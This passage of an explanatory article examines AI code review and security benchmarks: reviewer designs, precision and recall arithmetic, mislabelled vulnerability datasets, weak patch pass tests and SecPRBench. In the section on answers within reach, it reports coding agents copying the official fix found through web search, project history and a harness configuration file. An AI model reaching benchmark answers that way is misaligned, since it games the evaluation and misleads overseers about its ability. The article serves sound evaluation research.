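# AI code review as evidence of security, and what benchmarks can show about safe deployment

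## How AI code review and security benchmarks work

In AI code review, a language model reads a proposed change to a program and reports possible flaws before the change goes into the product. An AI reviewer consists of the model, its instructions and its tools. Some of the flaws it looks for are vulnerabilities, which an attacker can use to break a security rule, such as a rule about who may read which data. Researchers and companies compare AI reviewers on security benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers and a scoring rule. Developers cite the scores as evidence that a reviewer, a coding model or a whole product is safe to deploy. How well a score supports such a claim depends on what the reviewer had to work with, what the benchmark counted, and many other factors.

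### What happens to a proposed change

Software teams keep their code in a repository, a shared store of files and their history. A developer who wants to change something edits a separate copy and opens a pull request, which is a request to merge that copy into the main version. The pull request shows a diff, the lines the developer added or removed, with a little of the unchanged code around them. Traditionally a colleague reads the diff, comments on it and approves the merge, but an AI reviewer can now comment first.

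The diff leaves out much of what decides whether a change is secure. Suppose a developer adds a function that fetches an invoice by its number. The new lines may look fine, but a stranger could fetch somebody else's invoice if code in another file doesn't check the user's identity before calling the function. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in its own reviewer by giving GPT-5 access to the whole repository and the ability to run code. GPT-5 then caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than it did with the diff alone. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, though human raters judged the comments.

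Other companies have taken the same approach. GitHub's *New public preview features in Copilot code review* (October 2025) announced that the company's reviewer would call tools to collect code, directory structure and references from the rest of the project. The documentation of Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a more elaborate process. Several agents (copies of the model that work through a task in steps) examine the change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks each suspected problem against what the code does and discards the false ones. The system then ranks the rest by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. The amount of work behind an AI review therefore varies widely. Anthropic's takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25, whereas GitHub says that its reviewer usually needs less than 30 seconds.

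AI reviewers also differ in how much code they cover. According to GitHub's documentation, its reviewer skips dependency files such as package.json, which list the outside packages a program uses, so it would not read a line that swaps a sound package for a malicious one. By default, it reviews a pull request once and ignores later changes. It takes its custom instructions from the author's edited copy of the code, which helps with testing new instructions but also lets the author of a change alter the rules for reviewing it. Anthropic's reviewer does not start automatically on pull requests from forks, the copies of a repository that outsiders usually contribute from. If one of its reviews fails or times out, the check still ends with a neutral result that does not block the merge. When a pull request has no comments, the AI reviewer may therefore have read it all and found no problems,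 read only part of it, or not read it at all.

Even a complete review can leave a suspicion unreported. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat fewer detections in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want findings that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

Here P is a probability and C a cost. Suppose that a correct finding saves 10 units of cost, checking any finding takes 1, and a false alarm adds another 2. The quantity is then positive only if the finding has more than a 25% chance of being correct, so a reviewer that followed the rule exactly would not report a finding with a 20% chance. If a correct finding saved 100 units, the threshold would drop to about 3%. It therefore matters a great deal whether the reviewer can tell a serious flaw from a minor one before deciding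 whether to report it.

A person then has to act on the review. By default, GitHub's reviewer leaves a comment that does not count as an approval, although a preview feature lets a team accept its approval in place of a colleague's. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* calls approval "still a human call", and reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the tool. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. Both figures measure review activity. An author may change code in response to a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one, and neither figure covers flaws that drew no comment.

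### Human reviewers and static analysers

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how human reviewers check a change line by line for problems such as inconsistent error handling, missing edge cases and unsafe use of other components. Reviewers often know what the software is for, and they can ask the code's author what a line is meant to do. But their attention is limited, and they spend little of it on security.

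In *SeRe*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of code review concerns security. They collected 373,824 review entries from popular GitHub projects (an entry can hold several comments) and trained a classifier, which combines the votes of five small language models, to find those about security. It picked 6,732, or 1.8%, which is an undercount because the classifier misses more than half of the security entries. When annotators read a random sample of 3,727 entries, they found 151 about security, or 4.05%. An older study that Zhao and colleagues cite put the figure at 1% for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser.

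Zhao and colleagues attribute the low share largely to a lack of security expertise and the low priority reviewers give security, although the share alone does not prove that reviewers overlook vulnerabilities, since most changes may not contain any. Other evidence supports their explanation. They cite earlier work in which reviewers often flagged race conditions (errors in the timing of parallel operations) but often missed SQL injection, where an attacker inserts database commands into an input field. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined security fixes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects. The agents repeated a narrow set of weaknesses, including injection, and maintainers merged many of the flawed fixes while rejecting others over minor issues.

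A static analyser is a program that searches code for known patterns without running it. For example, one rule might match every place where text from a web form flows into a database query, and the analyser applies that rule consistently to every line of a large codebase. It cannot detect a flaw for which nobody has written a rule. The invoice example is probably such a flaw, because no general pattern determines which customer should see which invoice. A warning on a vulnerable change also doesn't mean that the analyser has found the vulnerability. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) cites a test by Charoenwet and colleagues on changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. A single analyser produced a warning on 52% of those changes and several analysers together on 78%, but at least 76% of the warnings were unrelated to the vulnerability.

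Yu and colleagues also ran an early comparison between language models and static analysers. They took 534 files from four open-source projects in which human reviewers had pointed out a security defect, and asked seven models to find it. Two of the researchers graded the answers by hand. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, named the right type of defect in the right place in 9.6% of its answers with its best prompt, and gave at least a useful pointer in 12.3%. GPT-4 scored 5.3% and 12.9%. No static analyser scored above 0.4% on the first measure or 1.2% on the second.

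The models did better than the analysers, but their scores were very low and the test conditions suited the analysers badly. Each tool received a single file without the rest of its project. CodeQL, a widely used analyser, could not run on the C++ half of the set because it needs to compile C++ code. In the Python half, 65% of the defects were race conditions, which static analysis handles poorly. The models also had no tools or access to the repository, and newer models have long since replaced them. The finding about repetition has probably lasted better. Yu and colleagues asked each question three times, and the two best models often gave answers of different quality to the same question. Static analysers don't vary in this way, which is one reason to run both. GitHub promised in October 2025 to combine its model with CodeQL, and its current documentation describes rule-based CodeQL checks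 as a complementary product.

### The parts of a benchmark

Like every security benchmark, the test by Yu and colleagues has four parts. The tasks are the 534 files. The ground truth, meaning the answers counted as correct, is the set of defects that human reviewers had pointed out. The scoring rule is the scheme for grading the answers. The harness, the program that gives a model its instructions, tools and limits, is here a prompt with one file in it. A different choice for any of these parts would have given the same model a different score.

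A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on which tasks are included, such as whether the files are short or long. On the 57 files short enough for every model in the study, DeepSeek-R1 with the plainest prompt gave a useful answer 24% of the time, compared with 12% across all the files it could process.

The ground truth limits what a benchmark can count as a success. Yu and colleagues labeled an answer "uncertain" if it missed the known defect but reported another that the graders could not confirm. By subtraction, about 56% of DeepSeek-R1's answers with its best prompt fall in this category. Some of those reports may have been real discoveries and many were probably false alarms, but the data don't show which were which. Trębacz and colleagues had the same problem at OpenAI, where one of their test sets held only issues that people had already identified. They point out that this test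 cannot show whether a new issue proposed by the reviewer is right.

Scoring rules can also misjudge answers. Zhao and colleagues turned part of their collection into a benchmark on which models write security comments, and scored each comment by its similarity to the human reviewer's. Hardly any model output matched a human comment exactly. In one example, the human had noticed that the program would never close a file reader under a certain condition. An older model produced the question "Why do we need to close the reader here?", which concerns the same reader but misses the flaw. A similarity measure can give that question some credit for the overlap, while a comment that describes the flaw in different words may score badly. Many benchmarks now use a judge model instead, a second language model that decides whether an answer matches the ground truth, but its mistakes then affect the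 score.

The harness affects a model's score. In OpenAI's experience with GPT-5, repository access changed the results of the same model. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and a developer who deploys the model with other tools or a tighter budget has not yet measured that combination.

### Recall, precision and the meaning of a clean report

Scoring a reviewer on detection comes down to counting four kinds of outcome. A true positive (TP) is a vulnerable item that the reviewer reports, and a false negative (FN) is a vulnerable item that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a safe item that it wrongly reports, and a true negative (TN) is a safe item that it passes. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

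- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the vulnerable items that the reviewer finds.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its reports that are right.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of the safe items that it wrongly reports.
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), the share of all items that really are vulnerable.

The classifier that Zhao and colleagues used to find security comments had high precision but low recall. It sorts comments rather than code, but the arithmetic is the same. Its precision was 92.75% and its recall 42.38%, which means that it picked 69 entries from the hand-labelled sample, 64 of them correctly, and missed 87 of the 151 it should have picked. Its precision alone would make it look excellent. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is even more misleading when the thing sought is rare. Zhao and colleagues also tried a plain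 keyword search, which found only about one in eight security entries but was still 93% accurate, while a program that always answered "not about security" would have been 96% accurate.

Yu and colleagues could measure something close to recall, but not a false positive rate, because every file in their test contains a known defect. Their main score would not have penalized a model that reported every conceivable defect in every file.

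Suppose a team runs an AI reviewer over 1,000 changes, of which 20 are vulnerable, a prevalence of 2%. The reviewer has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| | Reviewer reports a flaw | Reviewer reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable changes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Safe changes | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 113 | 887 | 1,000 |

Leaving aside the 98 false alarms, which have costs of their own, consider the 887 changes that come back clean. Five of them are vulnerable. The chance that a change with no report is vulnerable is 5 / 887, or about 0.6%, where before the review it was 2%. The review has cut the risk per change by a factor of about three and a half, which is worth having. In general, with prevalence p, recall r and false positive rate f,

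P(vulnerable, given no report) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The prevalence p is a property of the code under review, and benchmark scores don't include it. If the same reviewer, with the same recall and false positive rate, worked on a codebase where 10% of changes were vulnerable, a clean report would leave a risk of 3%, which is higher than the first team's risk before any review.

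The calculation also assumes that misses are spread randomly across types of flaw, which is rarely true. A reviewer with 75% recall may find nearly every injection flaw but rarely detect a missing identity check. If a team's main worry is customers reading each other's invoices, recall on the flaws that matter most to it would then be close to zero.

### Four claims that need different evidence

People who cite a benchmark score to support a release tend to conflate four claims: that the AI reviewer scores well on a test, that it finds flaws in this codebase, that this software is secure, and that this deployment is safe.

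To apply a benchmark result to their own codebase, developers need evidence that the benchmark's tasks resemble their code and that it was run with the harness they use. Resemblance is hard to judge by eye. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 named the right defect in 12.9% of its answers on Yu and colleagues' C and C++ files and in 5.8% on their Python files, a gap few people would have predicted. A more direct test is to run the reviewer, configured as the team will use it, on past vulnerabilities from the codebase and on a sample of changes the team has good reason to think safe. Results from live use also help. Trębacz and colleagues say that deployment inside OpenAI exposed inconsistencies in datasets the company had previously trusted. But live use by itself mostly yields evidence about the comments the reviewer makes, so somebody also has to look for the flaws it missed.

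Finding flaws does not make software secure until someone fixes them and checks that the fixes work. Security also depends on how many flaws remain. In the worked example, each clean change carries a 0.6% risk of containing a vulnerability. If the risks are independent, a team that merges 100 such changes has about a 43% chance of having merged at least one vulnerability, which may be all an attacker needs. The reviewer also looked only at changes, so older code, outside packages and skipped files need to be examined some other way. Calling software secure also requires stating which rules it must uphold and what access an attacker is assumed to have.

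A deployment is safe if the system, as people configure and use it, keeps the risk of harm below a stated level. An invoice program with no vulnerabilities can still expose every customer's data if an administrator leaves the default password in place or gives a coding agent free access to the live database. Conversely, a program with a known flaw may do no harm on an isolated machine that holds only made-up data. To argue that a deployment is safe, a developer therefore has to state which harms are at issue and how much harm is acceptable, and to supplement the code review with facts about permissions, isolation, monitoring and the response to failures. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a clean review "as a guarantee of safety rather than as one layer of defense". To say how much that layer contributes, the developer has to describe the other layers and give evidence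 for them too. An assurance case presents this evidence in a written argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use.

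## Benchmarks with wrong labels or weak pass tests

A benchmark score can support an argument for deployment only if the benchmark marks answers correctly, and some of the most widely used ones have not. In BigVul and Devign, two collections of code for testing vulnerability detectors, most of the functions labelled vulnerable were not vulnerable. Benchmarks for automatic repair often passed any patch that stopped a program from crashing, even if the patch broke something else.

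### How security fixes became wrong labels

To test whether a model can detect vulnerabilities, researchers need thousands of pieces of code that they know to be vulnerable or safe. Experts can't label that many by hand, so most researchers have used past fixes to label them. They collect commits (recorded changes to a repository) that fixed a vulnerability. If a commit changed a function (a named block of code), they label the old version vulnerable and the new version safe. They also label every untouched function safe. BigVul, a collection of C and C++ code from 2020, uses this method. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine-learning detectors from leading conferences and journals, and found that 36 used BigVul and 36 used Devign, another dataset.

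The rule mislabels code because a security fix often changes more than the flawed function. Suppose a function writes past the end of a block of memory because it isn't given the block's size. The developer adds the size as an input, and must then edit every function that calls this one to supply it. If ten functions call it, the dataset gains eleven "vulnerable" functions, only one of which has the flaw. Risse and colleagues attribute between 38% and 66% of the wrong labels they found, depending on the dataset, to such edits. Other wrong labels came from tidying, such as new comments or spacing. Just over half of the wrong labels in Devign came from commits that its creators had wrongly identified as security fixes.

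Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) also checked labels by hand in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, and added figures from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues. The table gives the share of functions labelled vulnerable that really were.

| Dataset | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 39% |
| Devign | 24% | 47% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% |

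The two teams' results for Devign differ by a factor of two, and an earlier team, Croft and colleagues, found about 80% of its labels correct. Part of the gap comes from counting rules, because Croft and colleagues included the labels on safe functions, which are more often correct, and accepted a function as vulnerable if it merely called a vulnerable one. Judgement also contributes, since the two researchers who labelled functions for Risse and colleagues initially agreed on only 82% of them, even though they could see the fix.

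Duplicate functions are another problem. Researchers usually train a detector on most of a dataset and test it on the rest, but Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test portion had an exact copy in the training portion, as did 18.9% in CVEfixes, another dataset. A model that has memorised its training code can classify those functions without analysing them.

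Randomly splitting functions into training and test sets leaked answers even where no function appeared twice. A random split ignores dates, so a model could train on the repaired version of a function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable version. Developers also tend to fix the same mistake in several functions with a single commit, and a random split spreads those functions across both sets. In real use, a detector has to learn from old code and judge new code, which is harder.

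### PrimeVul and the fall in one model's score

Ding and colleagues built a new dataset, PrimeVul, to remove these errors. They merged four existing collections, including BigVul, stripped out spaces and line breaks, and discarded every function that was then identical to another. They kept a function as vulnerable only if it met one of two conditions:

- It was the only function that the security fix changed.
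- The US National Vulnerability Database, which describes publicly known vulnerabilities, named the function in its entry, or named the file and the fix changed no other function in that file.

The researchers checked 50 functions for each condition by hand and found that 86% of the labels were right under the first condition and 92% under the second. With samples this small, the true figure for the second could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%, but either condition is a large improvement on BigVul. The stricter rules probably also leave PrimeVul with too few flaws that run through several functions, because such flaws often need fixes in several places.

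PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. Ding and colleagues sorted them by date, keeping functions from the same commit together, and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing. They also paired 5,480 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. The functions in each pair share at least 80% of their text, so a model that judges code by its general appearance will give both the same answer.

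Most papers in this field report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector with perfect precision and a recall of 10% has an F1 of about 18%.

Ding and colleagues trained and tested StarCoder2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on BigVul, where it scored an F1 of 68.26%. The same trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul's test set. The published accuracy and F1 imply that it found about 12 of the 695 vulnerable functions in that set and raised about 71 false alarms. Its accuracy rose from 96.2% on BigVul to 97.1% on PrimeVul, where a program that called every function safe would have reached 97.3%.

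Wrong labels explain only part of this fall. The model had been trained on BigVul, whose labels follow different rules from PrimeVul's. When Ding and colleagues trained it on PrimeVul instead, its F1 was 18.05%, which corresponds to finding about 85 of the 695 vulnerable functions, so 68% against 18% is a fairer comparison. F1 also drops when vulnerable code is rarer, even if the detector is no worse. About 4.5% of BigVul's functions are labelled vulnerable, compared with 2.7% in PrimeVul's test set. For a detector with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%, that difference alone would lower F1 from 66% to 61%. The rest of the fall must come from some mixture of better labels, fewer copies and the split by date, which the researchers did not test separately.

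Results on the pairs were even worse. StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul, labelled both members correctly in 2.3% of pairs and called both safe in 88.3%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got both right in 12.9%, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. This comparison slightly understates GPT-4's ability, because it called both members vulnerable in more than half of the pairs. When it gave the two members different answers, both were correct about 61% of the time, so it picked up a weak signal. These models are long out of date, and their scores don't show what an AI reviewer can do in 2026. The errors in the datasets matter more now, because any benchmark built from past fixes can repeat them. The labels in SecPRBench, a test on the changes that introduced real vulnerabilities, need validation for the same reason.

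### Functions that nobody can label alone

PrimeVul, like the older datasets, assumes that a person or model can tell from a single function whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues argue that this is usually impossible. Their first example is a function from TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, that divides a number by an input called num_splits. The program crashes if a caller passes zero, but this can't happen if every caller checks for zero first. The function's code is the same in both cases, so it can't determine the label.

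To find out how common such cases are, two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours reading 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. They judged 151 to be vulnerable. Confirming the flaw in each of the 151 required information from outside the function, usually about its inputs or the functions it calls. The researchers then took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to invent surrounding code that would make each one vulnerable, which they managed for 82.

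A function's text is still some evidence of whether the code is vulnerable. A function that divides without checking for zero is riskier than one that checks, and a human reviewer would be right to comment on it. A model could therefore do better than chance on such a test without being certain about any item. But the benchmarks scored only yes-or-no answers, so a sensible warning about the missing check would be marked wrong whenever the function's callers never passed it a zero.

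Risse and colleagues also offer an explanation for why models scored highly anyway. They trained a simple classifier on only the number of times each word appeared in a function, not the order of the words. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The classifier reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, where the best published detector had 96%, and 62% on Devign, where the best had 68%. A model can therefore achieve most of the best detector's score on these two datasets without understanding what the code does. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the published detectors use the same shortcuts. On DiverseVul, word counts gave only 11%, against 48% for the best detector, so such simple shortcuts can't account for the results there.

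Risse and colleagues suggest giving the model the whole repository, or asking it to produce a test case that demonstrates the flaw. Ding and colleagues also recommend more context, and concede that the single-function task "may be asking an impossible question". AI reviewers now commonly get access to the repository, so a score on isolated functions would be weak evidence of how well they perform, even if every label were right.

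### A stopped crash is a weak pass test

Many developers want an AI system to repair vulnerabilities as well as report them. Repair benchmarks usually give a coding agent a program with a known vulnerability and grade the patch it writes. Grading often uses a proof of concept, an input that triggers the vulnerability and crashes the program. The patch passes if the program no longer crashes on that input.

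The crash is only a symptom, however. A patch can stop it by correcting the underlying mistake, but also by rejecting that one input or by switching off the feature that contained the flaw. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, set out to measure how often this matters. The three researchers, from Northwestern University, collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug they retrieved the tests that the project's maintainers had added along with their own fix. They then graded every patch in four steps: 

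1. The program still builds.
2. It survives ten runs of the proof of concept.
3. It passes the tests the project already had.
4. It passes the tests the maintainers added with the fix.

One of the bugs was in the range() function of PHP, a programming language for websites. The function produces a list of values between two endpoints. PHP gives every type of value a number, and range() checked whether both endpoints were text by adding their type numbers. If decimals are numbered 5, text 6 and arrays (lists of values) 7, two pieces of text add up to 12, but so do a decimal and an array. PHP therefore treated the endpoints 9.9 and an empty array as two pieces of text, and crashed when it tried to read them.

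Le and colleagues compare two patches for this bug. The maintainers replaced the addition with a direct check of the two types. A more defensive patch keeps the addition but checks each endpoint just before PHP reads it, and raises an error if it is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass all of PHP's older tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a decimal with a number written as text, such as 9.9 and "0", and return a list of numbers. The maintainers' patch still does so, while the defensive one raises an error and breaks any website that relies on such calls. Only the test the maintainers added with their fix distinguishes the two patches.

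The researchers ran three generations of Anthropic's Claude models on the 112 bugs with the same harness.

| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7, the newest of the three, wrote patches that stopped the crash for 101 bugs, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainers' new tests. Nearly every patch passed the projects' existing tests, so those tests did little to distinguish good patches from bad ones.

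In Le and colleagues' figures, the number of stopped crashes rose by 14 between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, and the number of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose by 19. The gap between the two measures is large, but it narrowed slightly. These figures don't support their claim that the models improve much more slowly on the maintainers' tests than on stopping crashes.

A patch that fails the maintainers' tests also hasn't necessarily left the vulnerability in place. The defensive PHP patch closes the hole but breaks a feature. Other patches may leave the flaw open to a slightly different input, and some may be sound but behave differently from what the tests expect. Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the crash but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. This is convincing for patches that leave the flaw in place, since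 a team will stop looking for it. It seems too strong for the PHP patch, which a team under attack might want as a temporary fix.

The information in the prompt also affected the scores. Telling Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project raised the share of C and C++ bugs whose crashes it stopped from 72% to 92%, although that is a difference of five bugs out of 25. On the Go bugs, giving it the proof of concept as readable code raised the number of patches that passed the weaker test, stopping the crash, from 43 to 59 out of 62, while the number that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30.

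### Answers within the agent's reach

A benchmark built from past bugs has another weakness, because the correct fix is already public. Le and colleagues describe three runs in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found it:

- With web search on, an agent working on a Go compression library made four web requests after reading the bug report. The last of them fetched the maintainers' fix. Its final message cited the page.
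- In a copy of bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages, the researchers had left the project's full history in place. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related issue. The agent searched the history for it, found a commit with the change it needed, and reproduced it almost line for line.
- In an early version of the harness, the agent could read every file in the benchmark's own folder. It opened a configuration file that gave the location of the correct patch, and then made exactly the same edits.

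Searching the project's history was reasonable, and a human developer would have done the same. A harder pass test does not solve the problem, because a copied fix passes the maintainers' tests as easily as an original one. The patches from the web search and the project history both passed those tests.

Faults in a harness can also lower a score. In the Fiber web framework, an agent wrote a correct fix and extended an existing test to cover it. The maintainers' new test changed the same lines, so the edits clashed, and the harness couldn't insert the new test and recorded the fix as a failure. Le and colleagues report that such clashes can affect up to 32% of the cases in a full run. They now restore the test files to their original state before inserting the new tests. In other runs, Claude Code sent each command to a second, smaller model for a safety check. The researchers' setup couldn't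 reach that model, so every command waited about two minutes before it ran. A benchmark with a time limit would have counted these delays as the main model's failures.

Le and colleagues then reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets that other researchers use to evaluate patching, including five used with AI agents. None of these five dealt with all nine problems on Le and colleagues' list. SEC-bench, for instance, leaves the project's full history in place and grades patches only by whether the crash stops. No benchmark in the review blocked internet access at the network level. The review compared how the benchmarks work without rerunning them, so it shows that agents could have obtained answers in these ways but not how many did.

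Even with the history removed and the internet cut off, a model still has whatever it remembers from training. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured this using 21 logic bugs (errors in which a program breaks a rule it should follow) that became public between 2016 and 2026. The researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code. Claude Opus 5 and later models each recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards.

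A model that remembers a bug might have found it without the memory. When Claude Mythos 5.2 received the source code, it found 15 of the 21 bugs, with five of the nine that no model had recognised (56%) and ten of the other twelve (83%). Memory may explain some of that difference. But Claude Opus 4.5, which recalled none of the bugs, also did better on the twelve, finding four of them and one of the nine, so the remembered bugs were probably easier to find as well. There are too few bugs to separate the two effects precisely, but the five finds among the unrecognised bugs are good evidence that Mythos 5.2 can find bugs without remembering them.

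Le and colleagues similarly argue that if the models they tested had mostly been repeating the maintainers' fixes from memory, their patches should have passed the maintainers' tests much more often. This rules out memory as the main explanation for the failed patches, but it may still have contributed to some of Opus 4.7's 68 passes. *PatchBench* (2026) raises the same concern about a newer model. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, but the score doesn't show whether it reasoned its way to the patches, remembered them, or only suppressed the crash.

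### Tests that reject correct work

Pass tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified, which covers general programming rather than security, has 500 tasks in which a model must resolve a real issue in an open-source Python project. Automated tests decide whether it succeeded. The leading score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions for 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many patches that worked.

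OpenAI had picked the 138 tasks because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but about 82 of its 500 tasks were faulty. If no honest solution could pass those tasks, the highest fair score would be about 84%, not far above what the leading models had reached. OpenAI also concluded that training on the benchmark's problems and solutions had contaminated the results, which pushes scores up. The research organisation Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

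OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. A score that understates a model's dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems, can lead a developer to release the model with too few safeguards. Understating a skill does little harm when the skill is a selling point.

The maintainers' tests in the Northwestern study may have the same fault, because maintainers write a test to protect their own fix and may not think of other good solutions. Some of the 33 patches that stopped the crash but failed those tests could be acceptable, so 60.7% may understate Opus 4.7's success.

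### Checking a benchmark's scoring

If a benchmark is public, readers can check much of this themselves. The simplest check is to read a random sample of items and see whether the labels are right. In BigVul, only between a quarter and two fifths of the "vulnerable" labels were correct, so twenty items would have been enough to reveal the problem. Readers can also work out what a worthless method would score. For a detection benchmark, that could be a program that calls everything safe or a classifier that only counts words. For a repair benchmark, it could be a patch that deletes the vulnerable feature. If a worthless method comes close to the published scores, the benchmark is measuring something other than security skill.

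The scoring rule should also accept good answers. Le and colleagues added a bug to their set only after confirming that the maintainers' fix passed all four steps. That check catches broken tests, but not tests that accept only the maintainers' solution. Catching those requires writing a second correct patch that fixes the bug differently and running it through the same tests.

Other checks need information from whoever ran the benchmark. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* recommends asking vendors whether the score covers the maintainers' tests, whether the agent had internet access or the project's history, what the prompt said about building and testing the code, and how the vendor counted timeouts and pipeline errors. For example, if an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and runs out of time on 10, a vendor could report 70%, or leave out the timeouts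 and report 78%. The agent's logs are also worth requesting, since they will show any visit to the page with the official fix.

A reader can check for memorised answers by comparing a model's scores on bugs from before and after its training cutoff, though the later bugs may also be harder. Secret tasks offer better protection, but outsiders can't inspect their labels or tests. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must find and repair vulnerabilities in real repositories, publishes 100 tasks and withholds 150 to allow some inspection while limiting memorisation.

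A benchmark can also miscount real flaws that are missing from its answer key, a problem Yu and colleagues faced with their "uncertain" answers. In Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs, the models also found 316 other bugs, according to Help Net Security. A language model checked these, so some may be mistaken, but the maintainers had already fixed or known about 189 of them. A benchmark that treated every report outside its key as a false alarm would have counted those 189 real bugs against the models.

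## SecPRBench, a test on the changes that introduced real vulnerabilities

SecPRBench is a benchmark of 265 past code changes, each with a known vulnerability, from nine widely used open-source projects. An AI reviewer reads each change as if a developer had just proposed it, and gets credit only if it explains what is wrong. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models. The best found 78.1% of the vulnerabilities and the weakest 32.5%. These figures are more trustworthy than scores on BigVul or Devign, because the researchers confirmed most of the labels by running the code.

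### How the researchers built the tasks

Most earlier tests of security review undo the fix in repaired code and present the result as a new change. The reviewer then sees a diff that removes a security check, which is much easier to spot than the absence of one that nobody wrote. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much easier. Its benchmark, MalPR-Bench, includes 37 changes that reverse part of a fix, and the paper's own AI reviewer identified the vulnerability in all 37. On 19 changes from project histories in which a real fix had been incomplete, it identified the vulnerability in 14 with one model and 12 with another.

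Yang and colleagues instead use the introducing change, the one that first put the vulnerability into the software. These changes are hard to find because a security advisory usually names only the fix. Automatic tools trace the repaired lines back to the last commit that touched them, which may only have reformatted them. In *VULCONTEXTBENCH*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 307 supposed introducing changes from earlier datasets and their own tracing, and kept only 111. The most common fault was that the label pointed to a later edit, but some rejected changes were correctly labelled and introduced flaws that an attacker could not yet reach.

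SecPRBench started with more than 7,000 security records. The researchers narrowed these to 768 candidates and then to 265 cases, in four steps:

1. They collected vulnerabilities that developers fixed between January 2025 and June 2026 in curl, FFmpeg, Firefox, FreeType, OpenSSL, Redis, SQLite, V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and Wasmtime. They left out changes to more than 30 files or 2,000 lines.
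2. An AI agent, usually running Claude Sonnet 5, wrote a reference explanation of each flaw from the public record and the fix. It then searched the project's history for the introducing change.
3. The researchers combined each introducing change with the later fix to make a repaired companion, which keeps the new feature but removes the flaw.
4. They ran the same proof of concept on three versions of the code: before the change, after it, and after it with the repair. The failure had to be absent, then present, then absent again.

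The last step matters most because it would expose a change that only reformatted flawed code, since the proof of concept would already cause the failure in the earlier version. Automatic checks confirmed 217 cases, nearly all by this kind of replay. People decided the other 48 from the code and whatever test results they had. One of these was a race condition in Firefox that the error detector missed.

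Seven of the 265 changes were failed repairs of flaws that already existed. SecPRBench includes them because a reviewer should notice when a repair doesn't work. In one, a SQLite developer added a length check for 30 bytes where the program needed 46.

### The Wasmtime case

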